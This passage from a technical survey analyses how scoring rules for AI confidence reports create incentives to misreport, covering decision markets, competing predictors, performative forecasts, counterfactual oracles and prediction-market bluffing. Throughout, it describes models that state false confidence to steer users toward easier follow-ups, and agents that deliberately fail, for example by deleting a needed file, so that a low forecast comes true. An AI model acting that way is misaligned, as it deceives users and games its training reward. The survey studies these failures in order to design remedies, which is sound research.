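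The same thing can happen with a coding agent. Suppose it assigns patch A a 0.5 chance of passing the tests and patch B a 0.05 chance. If it reports these probabilities, the user tries A and the agent's expected Brier score is -0.25. If it instead reports 0.01 for A, the user tries B and the expected score rises to -0.0475. The false report improves the agent's score because B's result is easier to predict, but the user has probably wasted an attempt.

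Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric score, meaning one that treats all outcomes alike, solves this. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) presents the result as showing that no such score can guarantee that a single expert is honest about the chosen option when the principal always takes the option that looks best. With two outcomes, this is because G is convex and symmetric, so the expert prefers a near-certain failure to a promising gamble.

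### Choosing at random and reweighting the score

Chen and colleagues restore honesty by having the principal choose at random. The principal can strongly favour the best-looking option but must give every option some chance. If option a had probability c(a) and the principal took it, the expert's score on that option is divided by c(a). The expected total is then

sum over options of c(a) × (score on a) / c(a) = sum over options of (score on a)

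The probabilities cancel, so the expert expects the same total as if the principal had tried every option and scored every prediction. The expert therefore gains nothing by influencing the choice. For the two patches, the expected total is -0.2975 whichever one the user favours. Claiming 0.01 for patch A now lowers the expected total by (0.5 - 0.01)^2, or about 0.24, even if the user tries A only once in a hundred cases.

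Chen and colleagues compare the principal to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one question on each exam. Students will neglect any question that is unlikely to be graded, unless every question has some chance of being graded and the rarely graded ones count for more.

They also prove that giving every option a chance is necessary for this guarantee. If two experts' beliefs differ only about an option that the principal never takes, any given report earns both the same expected score, so no score can make each strictly prefer the truth. Wang and Pfeiffer show that the cancellation also works in markets where traders buy and sell securities, if each security pays 1/c(a). A later simulation in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) used such scores to train agents that each held part of the information needed for a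 decision.

The same weights work for conversations. Suppose a simulated user asks the easy follow-up with probability 0.9 after a report of 0.7, and with probability 0.1 after an honest report. Dividing the second score by the probability of the question asked gives an expected second-turn total of -0.26 after either report. The trainer must also divide the correctness reward by the same probability.

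Randomization requires the principal to sometimes take an option that everyone expects to be bad, which may be unacceptable outside a simulation. The weights also make training noisy, because an option with a 1% chance has its score multiplied by 100. Hudson notes that smaller probabilities require more training data, and that human decision makers may not know the exact probabilities of their own choices. A real user could follow up with any of countless sentences, so the method suits a simulator that picks from a short menu.

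### Paying for results

Another approach gives the expert a stake in the outcome of the decision. Chen and colleagues suggest asking an energy expert for a recommendation and paying them a percentage of the realized profit. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study what else the principal can learn this way. Their expert recommends an option and predicts its result, and the principal always follows the recommendation.

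They prove that every rule under which the expert recommends the best option amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the principal's project. In a simple case, the expert reports an expected payoff m, the project then yields y, and the expert receives

m y - m^2/2

This is like buying m shares at a rising price. The expert keeps buying until the next share costs as much as the expert expects it to pay, so m reveals the expected payoff. Holding shares also makes the expert want the project to succeed.

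RLCR, the correctness reward plus the Brier score, belongs to this family. When y is 1 or 0, y - (q - y)^2 simplifies to 2qy - q^2, which is twice the payment above with q in place of m. This also shows why RLCR encourages a model to pick its best answer and report its confidence honestly.

RLCR still rewards a model for steering a conversation, because it rewards right answers to whatever questions come up, while the user wants right answers to their own questions. A trainer could instead reward what the user wants from the whole conversation, such as a finished piece of work, but would then have to measure it. Hudson objects that a principal's full preferences are hard to specify, and that the method can fail when outcomes change those preferences or the principal's ability to report them. The trainer doesn't have to specify the preferences in advance, since rating the result afterwards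 is enough, but a model that can influence the rating has a new reason to manipulate.

The method also elicits little information. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that such a rule can strictly reward honesty only about the expected payoff of the recommended option and about things the principal observes separately. A bonus for accuracy about anything else would reward recommending options with predictable results. A coding agent rewarded this way could honestly report its chance of finishing the task, but it would have no strict incentive to report accurately which tests would fail along the way.

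Boeken and colleagues find an exception when any two options differ in expected payoff by more than a known gap, which few conversations guarantee. If the payoff lies between 0 and 1, the principal can add a proper score, also between 0 and 1, multiplied by that gap. With a gap of 0.1, choosing a worse option because it is more predictable gains at most 0.1 from the score and loses more than 0.1 in expected payoff.

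### Scoring two predictors against each other

Hudson avoids both random choice and any need to score the principal's preferences. Two predictors forecast the result of every option, the principal takes one, and each predictor earns its own score minus the other's. With the Brier score, if both know that the chosen option has probability p and report q1 and q2, the first predictor expects

[G(p) - (q1 - p)^2] - [G(p) - (q2 - p)^2] = (q2 - p)^2 - (q1 - p)^2

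G(p) cancels out. A more predictable option would raise both predictors' scores equally, so neither gains by pushing the principal towards it, and they compete only on accuracy.

The principal judges each option by the more favourable of the two predictions and takes the option that looks best. The main theorem shows that honest reporting by both predictors is then an equilibrium, meaning that neither can gain by changing its report alone, and that in every equilibrium the principal takes the option that is actually best. Predictors have a strict incentive to be honest about the option taken and no incentive to lie about the others.

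The proof first shows that both predictors have an expected score of zero in any equilibrium. Suppose one predictor overstates a bad option and the principal takes it. If the other predictor states the true probability for that option, the choice stays the same, because the principal uses the more favourable prediction. The honest predictor then has a positive expected score and the other a negative one. If a predictor instead understates the best option, the other can report it truthfully, so the principal chooses it and the honest predictor again has a positive expected score. Neither situation can therefore be an equilibrium.

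The theorem requires the principal to ignore the less favourable forecast, which may be hard when the forecasts conflict. With exactly two predictors, averaging their forecasts also works for principals with ordinary expected-value preferences. Predictions about options not taken can still be false. If the principal always took an option on which the predictors disagreed, where there was one, honesty would be strictly optimal for every option, but small errors could lead to a terrible choice. Hudson instead suggests occasionally choosing at random among options that are good enough, which secures honest forecasts for those options without risking the worst ones.

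This result depends on both predictors knowing the same true probabilities. If the second sincerely believes the probability is r rather than p, the first expects a score of (r - p)^2 from an honest report, so it gains by steering the principal towards options on which the second is most wrong. If the second is uninformed and always reports 0.5, the expected score is (p - 0.5)^2, which is highest for the most predictable options, so the incentive to favour them returns in full.

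Hudson tested the idea with small neural networks that predicted which of eight outcomes would follow from each of eight actions. A simulated principal was more likely to choose actions with high predicted value. Hudson passed gradients through the principal's choice during training, so the networks could learn how changing a prediction would affect that choice.

Without competition, the networks became the most accurate on the actions taken, but their accuracy over all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply. The principal's payoff stopped improving at about that point. With competition, both kinds of accuracy and the payoff kept rising. This held when a network competed with a frozen copy of itself and when random changes to the network produced two slightly different predictions. The second result suggests the method tolerates small differences in belief, but predictors with different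 information weren't tested.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with networks that had already learned to manipulate the choice. Competing with an identical copy reduced the manipulation about as well as blocking the gradient through the principal's choice. Competition between slightly different predictions reduced it faster and further. These results make the mechanism credible. However, the networks received the incentive to steer the choice as an exact gradient, whereas a language model would have to discover it by trial and error.

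*Decision-Relevant Predictions* (Hudson, Sosis and Petrov, 2026), a follow-up, extends the competition to the choice of what to predict. One agent summarizes the possible outcomes in a few groups, and the method rewards a second agent for splitting those groups in a way that changes the principal's decision. The researchers applied this to language models that select a few unit tests to help a weaker model judge which of two programs is better. They still assume shared beliefs, but show that one model without memory between calls can play both roles. This would be convenient for training, since two calls to the same model also start from the same knowledge.

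### Repairs for conversations

The simplest solution is to fix the questions in advance. A trainer can take recorded conversations, keep every user message unchanged, and have the model supply only the answers and confidence reports. V(q) is then the same for every report, so the sum of Brier scores is incentive compatible again. Blocking the gradient in Hudson's experiment had a similar effect.

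This works for an interview or a list of quiz questions. It works less well when a user's message refers to an answer that the model didn't give, and it is impossible for an agent whose own edits determine what it has to work on next. The model also gets no practice with users who react to its confidence. If it has already learned to use its reports to influence which questions come next, the only penalty in this training is the usual one for misreporting.

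A trainer can let follow-up questions depend on the model's answers but not on its reported confidence. The model writes its confidence in a separate field, and a program removes that field before the simulated user reads the answer.

The reported confidence has to be hidden almost completely. If the simulated user sees it in one conversation out of ten, and the model can't tell which, the false report in the two-turn example still gains 0.024 on average, more than the 0.01 it loses. The answer must not reveal the confidence either, because a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure" can influence the user without being scored. For an agent that picks its own next step, the program also has to remove old reports from the text the agent reads.

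Hiding the confidence report from the user, even perfectly, only stops the model from steering the conversation through the report. The model can still steer through its answers, for example by leaving out a difficult detail so that the user doesn't ask about it. And once the product shows confidence to users, conversations may take directions that never came up in training.

The third repair keeps the report visible and subtracts a baseline that adjusts for each question's difficulty. If the trainer knows the model's chance p of being right on a follow-up, it can subtract the honest expected score, -p(1 - p), from the actual Brier score. With the correctness reward, the baseline is p^2. An honest model's expected score is then zero on every follow-up, easy or hard, so it gains nothing by choosing between them.

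GRPO's usual baseline, the average total reward of conversations with the same prompt, doesn't do this. In the two-turn example, suppose we sample one conversation with the honest report, which totals -0.49, and one with the false report, which totals -0.26. Subtracting their average leaves -0.115 and +0.115, so training still favours the false report. To remove the incentive, the trainer has to correct the reward for the second question before adding it to the reward for the first.

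The baseline must also be accurate. If the trainer estimates the chance of success on the easy follow-up as 0.95 instead of 0.99, the model keeps a gain of 0.038 and still gets more reward by lying. If the trainer estimates p from n attempts, the resulting estimate of p(1 - p) is on average (n - 1)/n times the true value. For n = 16, this bias makes the hard question look worse than the easy one by 0.015, which is again enough to reward the lie. Multiplying the estimate by n/(n - 1) corrects the bias.

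The trainer should not calculate the baseline from the confidence report it is scoring. With -q(1 - q) as the baseline, the best report for a belief of 0.9 would be 0.7. If the baseline is instead based on other models' success rates, a model could gain by steering towards questions on which it does better than the others.

The trainer can avoid estimating difficulty by adapting Hudson's frozen copy. At each turn, it samples a second confidence report from the same model for the same answer and subtracts the second report's score from the first's. Both reports come from the same distribution, so the expected difference is zero on every question, even if the model is badly calibrated. If the training also rewards correctness, the trainer must sample and grade a second answer too, because the correctness reward would cancel out if both reports shared an answer. This method roughly doubles the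 computation for each turn and requires a way to return to the same point in the conversation.

A more serious drawback of all difficulty baselines for agents is that they cancel the reward for useful work as well as for steering. Suppose an agent spends a turn reading documentation, which raises its chance of getting the next step right from 0.5 to 0.99. A baseline that adjusts to the new chance removes the reward for that improvement. The trainer can reward task completion separately, but then a false report that leads to an easier path may receive part of that reward.

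## When the report changes the outcome it predicts

A confidence report can also change the outcome it predicts. For example, a low report may bring in a human who finishes the job, and a report of 0.9 may lead the user to give the agent more time, which helps make the report true. We write P(q) for the probability of the event after the model has reported q. The earlier proofs treated this probability as a constant p, so an honest report was q = p. When the probability depends on the report, we first have to define an honest report.

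### Correct forecasts as fixed points

A forecast q is usually considered correct if it equals P(q), the probability of the event once q has been announced, which makes q a fixed point of P. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) adopt this as their standard of honesty in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, because readers of a report of 0.7 can then rely on the event having a 0.7 chance.

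Some situations have no fixed point. Boeken and colleagues give the example of a government that orders social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a Covid-19 wave is above 0.5, where the wave comes if and only if there is no distancing. A forecast above 0.5 makes the true probability 0, and any other forecast makes it 1, so every forecast is wrong. The best report under the Brier score is exactly 0.5, which scores -0.25 and makes the wave certain.

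The problem in this example is the jump in policy at one half. If P is continuous, at least one fixed point exists. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces this result to work by Grunberg and Modigliani and by Simon in 1954.

### A linear example

Suppose P(q) = a + bq, where b measures how strongly the report influences the event. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.3, the event has a 0.5 chance after a report of 0 and a 0.8 chance after a report of 1. The fixed point is a/(1 - b), or about 0.714. Under the Brier score, the reporter expects

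-P(q)(1 - P(q)) - (q - P(q))^2

These are the same two terms as before, but now the first one also depends on the report. At the fixed point the second term is zero, and a small exaggeration barely changes it. The first term improves immediately, because the exaggeration moves the event further from 0.5 and makes it more predictable. Replacing P(q) with a + bq gives

-a + (2a - b)q - (1 - 2b)q^2

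If b is below one half, this peaks at q = (2a - b)/(2(1 - 2b)), provided that this lies between 0 and 1. In the example, the best report is 0.875. The true probability is then 0.7625, so the report is 0.1125 too high. The table adds two other cases:

| | a = 0.5, b = 0.3 | a = 0.1, b = 0.8 | a = 0.9, b = -0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed point | 0.714 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Expected Brier score there | -0.204 | -0.25 | -0.188 |
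| Best report | 0.875 | 0 or 1 | 0.714 |
| True probability after it | 0.7625 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.757 |
| Expected Brier score | -0.194 | -0.10 | -0.186 |

In the middle column, the report influences the outcome so strongly that the expected score curves upwards. The only correct report, 0.5, earns the lowest expected score, and the reporter does best by reporting certain success or certain failure. In the last column, low confidence brings help, which makes success more likely and the low report less accurate. The reporter then slightly understates its confidence.

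A correctness reward of 1 strengthens these incentives, because the reporter also gains from making success more likely. In the first column, the best report rises to 1, while the true probability is 0.8. In the last column, it falls to 0.64, while the true probability is 0.77, because the agent understates its chance of success to get more help.

### Why another proper score does not restore honesty

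The same calculation works for any proper score. The expected score is the height at P(q) of the tangent to G at q, where G is the honest expected score. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, it satisfies

q - P(q) = (slope of P at q) × G'(q)/G''(q)

At a fixed point the left side is zero, but the right side is zero only if the report has no influence or G is flat there. For the Brier score, G'(q)/G''(q) is q - 0.5, so the error is b(q - 0.5). In the first example this is 0.3 × 0.375 = 0.1125, as before.

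*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) proves the failure for two kinds of influence. In the drift model, the probability moves from its original value p towards the report, as when a forecast of inflation makes people buy early. The first linear example is a drift model with p = 0.714. In the reversion model, extreme forecasts move the probability towards 0.5, as when supporters of a sure winner stay at home on election day. In both models, unless p is 0, 0.5 or 1, reporting p is not even a local maximum under any strictly proper score. The drift result matters more, because in the reversion model a report of p usually changes the probability and so wouldn't be a correct forecast anyway.

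Chan also adds audits that fine the reporter when the report q differs from p. If the expected fine is (q - p)^2, the best report in the example falls from 0.875 to 0.76, and a fine ten times as large lowers it to 0.72. No finite multiple of this fine brings the best report to p, because near p the fine grows more slowly than the gain from exaggerating. Chan's solution is to pay the reporter a constant amount and rely on the audit alone. That makes honesty optimal, but the auditor needs to know p, and Chan notes that it is unclear how to fine an algorithm.

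Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is the normal case. For a smooth influence function drawn at random from a broad class, there is zero probability that any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1 is optimal. They also prove that if the slope of P never exceeds L in absolute value, the error under the Brier score is at most L × |q - 0.5|, and so at most L/2. If L is below 1, the distance to the fixed point is at most L/(1 - L) × |q - 0.5|. The first linear example reaches both bounds.

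These limits depend on the score, so a designer can choose a score that makes the ratio G'(q)/G''(q) small everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues use an exponential curve, G(q) = e^(Kq). The ratio is then 1/K, and the error in the linear example is 0.3/K. With K = 30, the best report is 0.729 and the true probability is 0.719.

But the penalty for a misreport then depends heavily on the belief. With K = 30, the same small misreport lowers the expected score more than three million times as much at a belief of 0.75 as at 0.25, so training would hardly correct errors at low probabilities. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score with this kind of guarantee has a similar problem, which grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks. With three possible outcomes, no proper score can make the error arbitrarily small for a given strength of influence. In simulations with five outcomes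 and the Brier score, the average distance between the best report and the true distribution was 0.10.

### Choosing between self-fulfilling forecasts

Several forecasts may each be correct if announced. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers react by withdrawing money, and the announced probability equals the resulting chance of a run at three fixed points: 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. The expected Brier score is -0.09 for a report of 0.1 or 0.9 and -0.24 for 0.6. Under the paper's formula for the readers' reaction, however, the best-scoring report is 1, which raises the chance of a run to 94.6% and has an expected score of -0.054.

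The exponential score keeps reports near fixed points but still favours one of them, here the one where a run is most likely. Its mirror image favours the one where a run is least likely. All three forecasts would come true, so we can't choose between them on accuracy. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists what to incentivise in such cases as an open problem.

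Heitzig proposes removing the choice by having the system report a set of probabilities, selected by a rule decided in advance. When influence is simple and positive, the set is the interval from the probability without any report to the fixed point that repeated forecasting would reach. If the event in the first linear example had a 0.6 chance without a report, the system would report "0.6 to 0.714". This is a sensible way to answer questions, but it is hard to turn into a training reward because proper scores do not easily elicit sets.

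Training can also reach a fixed point without rewarding influence. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss repeatedly fitting the forecaster to the outcomes of its previous forecasts. In the first linear example, reports of 0.5 lead to success 65% of the time, so the next round trains the model to report 0.65. Later rounds train it to report 0.695, then 0.709, approaching 0.714. Each round treats the outcomes as given, so it doesn't reward a report for making the event more predictable. GRPO does, because it compares sampled reports by their scores on the outcomes they helped to produce, and this pushes the model towards 0.875.

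### Conditional forecasts

In the Covid-19 example, the forecaster could give both the chance of a wave with distancing and the chance without it. Forecasts of 0 with distancing and 1 without it can both be correct, whatever the government does. Likewise, an agent could report the chance of success if it is left alone and the chance if a human takes over.

Boeken and colleagues call such a target forecast-invariant, meaning that once we know which action people took, the forecast makes no further difference to the outcome. This holds if the forecast works only through that action and no hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome. It fails if a pessimistic report also makes the human helper less careful. Boeken and colleagues prove that when we know only which variables influence which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed exactly when the action separates the forecast from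 the outcome in this way.

Even when a correct forecast exists, a false one can score higher. Suppose the agent has a 0.5 chance of success alone and a 0.95 chance with help, and users help only when the forecasts are clearly wrong. If the agent reports honestly, it works alone and its expected score is -0.25. If it reports 0.85 for success with help, it gets help and its expected score is -0.0475 - 0.01 = -0.0575. The false forecast is about the condition that occurs, so the trainer scores it, but the agent still does better than it would by reporting honestly. Boeken and colleagues' impossibility theorem generalizes this. If people may respond to forecasts in any way, no ordinary scoring rule always makes correct forecasts optimal, apart from degenerate ones such as a constant.

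They offer two solutions with different assumptions. The first adds a small proper score to the payoff, as described earlier for scored advice. It requires a known gap between payoffs, a forecast-invariant target, and people who always take the action that looks best.

The other solution makes no assumption about how people respond, as long as a correct forecast exists. It keeps the penalty for inaccuracy, (q - P(q))^2, and drops the part of the Brier score that depends on predictability. The trainer can't observe P(q) but can estimate the penalty without bias by watching at least two independent outcomes after the same forecast. With two outcomes y1 and y2, their estimator simplifies to

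(y1 - q)(y2 - q)

Since the outcomes are independent, the average of this product is (P(q) - q)^2. If the reward is the negative of this product, the best reports in the linear examples are exactly the fixed points, including 0.5, which got the worst Brier score.

For a language model, the trainer would save the state right after the report and run the rest of the episode twice. This at least doubles the compute for that part of the episode and is impossible with most real users. The reward also gives the agent no incentive to gather information, since a correct report of 0.5 earns as much as a correct report of 1. Adding a correctness reward brings back the exaggeration. In the first linear example, a reward of 1 for success would again make 1 the best report.

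### Scoring only forecasts that nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) try to remove the report's influence on the outcome. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. Their counterfactual oracle occasionally has its answer hidden from everyone, which they call an erasure. An automatic system then waits for the outcome and scores the answer. The oracle gets no reward when people read its answer, so its reward depends only on its accuracy in the hidden cases. An ordinary proper score works again because the answer cannot affect anything in those cases.

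The oracle therefore predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would have earned 6, a forecast of 6 led to a profit of 7.8. Only a forecast of 10.5, the fixed point, would have come true. The network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were hidden, but not when people read them.

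Heitzig objects that a counterfactual report describes a situation that no longer exists once someone has read it. Whether this matters depends on how the report is used. A person deciding whether to help an agent needs to know its chance of success without help, which the counterfactual report gives. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) makes a similar point about warnings, which should prevent the outcomes they predict. The objection is stronger when users take the reported number as the final chance of success.

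The method has other costs:

- The oracle learns only from hidden answers. If the trainer hides one in twenty, the other nineteen teach it nothing about its confidence.
- Someone must still carry out the action in question. To learn whether a medical treatment works, doctors have to give it even though nobody has read the forecast.
- Nobody may respond to an erasure by asking a second oracle, because the first would then be predicting a world shaped by the second one's answer.

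### Agents that forecast their own success

Even when nobody else reacts to the report, an agent can make its forecast come true through its own later actions. Suppose it would succeed with probability 0.6 if it tried, and the Brier score is the whole reward. Trying and reporting 0.6 scores -0.24 on average, while reporting 0 and then deleting a necessary file scores 0. The forecast of 0 is a fixed point and perfectly calibrated. *Prospective Hindsight* (2026) sorts agents' attempts by forecast and result, and labels foreseen failures "calibrated incompetence". That label covers both failures the agent could not avoid and failures it caused.

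This resembles confidence reward hacking, except that the agent makes its forecast before taking the actions that decide the outcome. The trainer therefore can't use the earlier remedy of scoring only the text after the answer, and the forecast changes the reward for those actions. Suppose the agent honestly reports a 0.2 chance of success and then discovers an easy fix. Under the Brier score, success scores -0.64 and failure scores -0.04, so even an agent that never planned to fail has a reason to ignore the fix.

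Under the Brier score, success after a report of q earns 2q - 1 more than failure, so failure earns more whenever the report is below 0.5. Adding a correctness reward of 1 raises the difference to 2q, so success never earns less. Every reward that passes the earlier test of Tan and colleagues has this property. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) pursued the same aim for human forecasters, who might, for example, delay a project to make their prediction come true.

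Long episodes need a larger reward for success. Suppose the agent makes N reports and the trainer subtracts the sum of their Brier scores from a reward of 1 for success. An agent that honestly reports a constant belief p then expects p - Np(1 - p), which is negative whenever p is between 0 and 1 - 1/N. With forty reports, an agent with a 95% chance of success would do better to report 0 throughout and deliberately fail. To prevent this, the trainer can either make the reward for success at least N or divide the sum of the scores by the planned number of reports.

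Keeping reports honest is a separate problem from removing the incentive to fail, and it is easier when reporters predict their own actions than when other people react to the report. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) studies workers who declare how likely they are to take each action the next day. Under a strictly proper score, workers do best to declare their plans truthfully, whatever those plans are. The best declaration is also self-fulfilling, because the worker still wants to follow the plan when the day comes. The linear examples lack this property because the reporter doesn't control other people's reactions.

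The score can distort the action instead. In Oka and colleagues' example, a photographer prefers to work by day in sunshine and at night in rain. If the maximum reward for her prediction is 5, she reports a 90% chance of working by day and chooses the better time in any weather. If the maximum is 10, she reports that she is certain to work by day and does so even in rain, when working at night would have been worth 8 more to her. A large calibration reward could make a coding agent stick to a predictable approach after finding a better one.

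The other results only partly apply here. The limits on error are of little use because they assume weak influence over the outcome, and an agent that can fail on purpose has a lot of influence. Conditioning on what other people do doesn't constrain the agent's own actions. Counterfactual oracles fail too, because the agent still acts when nobody else reads its forecast and can still make the forecast true.

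The estimate from two outcomes still works if the agent acts separately in each run and nobody else reacts to the report. It gives every correct forecast the same reward, so the agent gains nothing by failing. Any reward for success, however small, then gives the agent a reason to try.

Agents trained to forecast their own results have shown no clear sign of learning to fail on purpose. Hathidara credits each step with the episode's success plus that step's Brier score. Apart from small extra terms, this is the safe combination for a single report, so an agent gains nothing by failing deliberately. The agents' success rate on household tasks was between 18.9% and 20.3% after training, compared with 20.1% before. In TextWorld, a set of text-based games, it rose from 14.6% to 26.2%.

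*ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) is a less clear-cut case. It trains a coding agent to predict whether its next check will pass and to say whether it trusts that prediction. A trusted prediction that comes true earns a reward even if it predicted failure. This is reasonable, since a script that reproduces a bug should fail before the fix. A separate supervised loss trains the prediction itself, so the reward does not teach the agent to make predictions that are easy to fulfil. But the reward does train the agent's actions, so the agent can gain by running checks that it knows will fail. The agent also earns a reward for solving the whole task. It solved 57.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software bugs, 6.2 percentage points more than a matched model trained without predictions.

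## What prediction markets show about repeated reports

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price is an estimate of the event's probability. A trader can trade many times, and others react to each new price in between. A model that states its confidence throughout a conversation is in a similar position, because its user reacts to each report before it makes the next.

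Most of the theory assumes the market scoring rule described earlier, with the logarithmic score. The rule pays each trader the score of the new probability minus the score of the old one.

### Why a second trade changes the first

Someone who trades only once can't affect the price before their trade, so their profit depends only on the score of their own report, and reporting honestly maximizes that score in expectation. A trader who believes 0.8 and finds a price of 0.5 expects a profit of 0.193 from moving the price to 0.8, and less from any other move. *Gaming Prediction Markets* (Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2009) shows that honesty is also the best strategy for the last trade of someone who trades several times. But an earlier trade can mislead other traders, and whoever made it can then profit by correcting their mistakes.

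Suppose Alice and Bob each see one fair coin flip and trade in a market on whether both coins landed heads. The price starts at 0.25. Alice trades, then Bob, then Alice again. An honest Alice moves the price to 0.5 if she sees heads and to 0 if she sees tails. If Bob trusts her, he moves the price from 0.5 to 1 if his own coin shows heads and to 0 if it shows tails.

Suppose Alice sees tails. An honest trade earns her 0.288. If she moves the price to 0.5 instead, she loses 0.405, but half the time Bob then moves it to 1. Alice knows the event is impossible, so she moves the price down to 0 and makes an unlimited profit, because a report of 1 on a false claim scores minus infinity.

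Bob should therefore be less trusting. Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues work out an equilibrium for a version of this game in which Alice must trade either honestly or as if she had seen heads. With fair coins, she bluffs one time in three when she sees tails. A Bob with heads then thinks there is a 75% chance that her coin also shows heads, so he moves the price only to 0.75:

| Alice's coin and first price | Bob's coin and price | Alice's last price | Alice's profit | Bob's profit |
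|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, 0.5 | Heads, 0.75 | 1 | 0.981 | 0.405 |
| Heads, 0.5 | Tails, 0 | 0 | -0.405 | 0.693 |
| Tails, bluffs 0.5 | Heads, 0.75 | 0 | 0.981 | -0.693 |
| Tails, bluffs 0.5 | Tails, 0 | 0 | -0.405 | 0.693 |
| Tails, honest 0 | Either, 0 | 0 | 0.288 | 0 |

When Alice sees tails, a bluff earns 0.981 or loses 0.405 with equal probability. The average is 0.288, the same as for an honest trade, so she has no reason to bluff more or less often. The last price is right in every row, but bluffing harms anyone who acts on an earlier one. Users of a model's confidence reports usually do act on earlier reports.

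### Evidence that overlaps and evidence that fits together

If Alice may also leave the price alone at first, she does better still. Bob then trades on his own coin only, and Alice makes the last trade knowing both. These are the expected profits before anyone sees a coin:

| Alice's first move | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Always honest, Bob trusts her | 0.216 | 0.347 |
| Bluffs one time in three with tails | 0.288 | 0.275 |
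| No trade | 0.347 | 0.216 |

The two traders' profits always add up to 0.562, because the final price matches the true outcome whatever Alice does first. She can only change how they split that total. Seeing one coin gives little information about whether both landed heads, but learning the second as well gives the answer, so whoever trades last has the advantage.

With another kind of evidence, the advantage reverses and Alice loses by waiting. Suppose an event has a 50% chance, and Alice and Bob each run a test that is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The first to report expects to gain 0.193 and the second only 0.126, because the second test partly repeats the information from the first.

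Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues prove general versions of both results:

- If the traders' signals are independent once we know the outcome, as with the two tests, honest trading at the first opportunity is an equilibrium. It is the only one if every signal is informative and no two signals lead to the same belief.
- If the signals are independent of each other and jointly influence the outcome, as with the coins, honest trading is not an equilibrium when someone trades more than once. If trading can go on forever, no equilibrium reveals all the information after a finite number of trades. This result excludes special cases in which one trader's signal can make another's irrelevant.

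*What You Jointly Know Determines How You Act* (Gao, Zhang and Chen, 2013) shows what traders do in the second case when the market has a fixed number of turns. In every equilibrium, if one trader's last turn comes after another's, the later trader reveals nothing until the other can no longer trade. Strictly, the theorem also excludes the two coins, because Alice's coin no longer matters if Bob sees tails, but the table shows the same incentive to delay. When signals are dependent in both senses, Gao and colleagues find that some markets have an honest equilibrium, but they have no general rule for telling which.

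According to Gao and colleagues, a laboratory study by Jian and Sami confirmed the behaviour the theory predicts when participants knew the order of trading in advance.

### Making later trades count for less

The University Record's *Bluffing could be common in prediction markets, study shows* reports on a mathematical model by Stanko Dimitrov and Rahul Sami in which bluffing is profitable under a wide range of conditions. They suggest charging traders for later trades. Chen, Dimitrov, Sami and colleagues develop this idea into a discounted market, which multiplies the profit or loss on each successive trade by a smaller factor.

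In the coin game, Alice loses money on her first trade when she bluffs and recovers it on her second. If the second trade counts half as much as the first, she bluffs one time in fifteen when she sees tails, instead of one in three. If it counts 90% as much, she still bluffs 27% of the time. As long as the second trade counts at all, she sometimes bluffs, because if Bob trusted her fully, she could again make unlimited profit by bluffing.

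Chen, Dimitrov and colleagues prove that when two traders with independent signals take turns indefinitely in a market, discounting makes the price approach the right probability exponentially fast in every equilibrium. They measure the remaining error by the expected Kullback-Leibler divergence between the price and the probability that someone with all the information would state. For the two coins, the error starts at 0.562. With a discount factor of 0.5 per round of two trades, their formula guarantees an error of at most 0.262 after one round. With a factor of 0.9, it guarantees no improvement until the third round, when the upper limit is 0.483.

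Traders in these markets get all their information before trading opens, so rewarding early trades more has no downside. But an agent that runs tests as it works gets most of its evidence late, and heavily discounting later reports would reduce its incentive to report that evidence accurately.

### Stakes outside the market

Traders may also care about what people do with the price. A drug company trading in a market on the coming flu season would profit from a high forecast if health officials use it to decide how much vaccine to buy. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, use this example to study a trader who receives an extra payment that rises with the final price. A second trader trades once after the first.

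If everyone knows about the outside payment, the market can still end at the right price, but the first trader may have to pay to be believed. Suppose Alice assigns the event a probability of either 0.8 or 0.2, depending on her evidence, and receives an outside payment of twice the final price. Bob has no evidence of his own, so he sets the price to the probability he infers from Alice's trade. If Alice's probability is 0.2 but she convinces Bob it is 0.8, her outside payment rises by 1.2. Moving the price to 0.8 would cost her only 0.832 in the market, so Bob can't trust that price.

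An Alice who really believes the probability is 0.8 can solve this by moving the price to about 0.877. An Alice without good evidence would lose the full 1.2 by copying her, so Bob trusts the move and returns the price to 0.8. The Alice with good evidence loses only 0.024 by exaggerating. Chen, Gao and colleagues compare this to Michael Spence's model of education, in which productive workers get degrees because less productive workers would find them too costly.

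This works because the logarithmic score has no lower bound. Under the Brier score, someone who believes 0.2 can lose at most 0.64 by misreporting, so no report, not even 1, could convince Bob in this example.

In other equilibria, the first trader sets the same price whatever the evidence, so some information never reaches the market. If the second trader isn't sure whether a large outside payment exists, no equilibrium reveals all the information. Most users face similar uncertainty with a model because they don't know how its training rewarded their approval.

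Huang and Shoham (2014), in *Price Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, consider a manipulator who has no evidence and wants only a high final price, even at a loss. An honest trader who knows about the manipulator ignores their trade. If the honest trader suspects nothing, the manipulator does best by imitating someone with the strongest possible evidence. If the honest trader is somewhat suspicious, the manipulator chooses at random among several of the strongest signals, because always choosing the strongest would look too suspicious.

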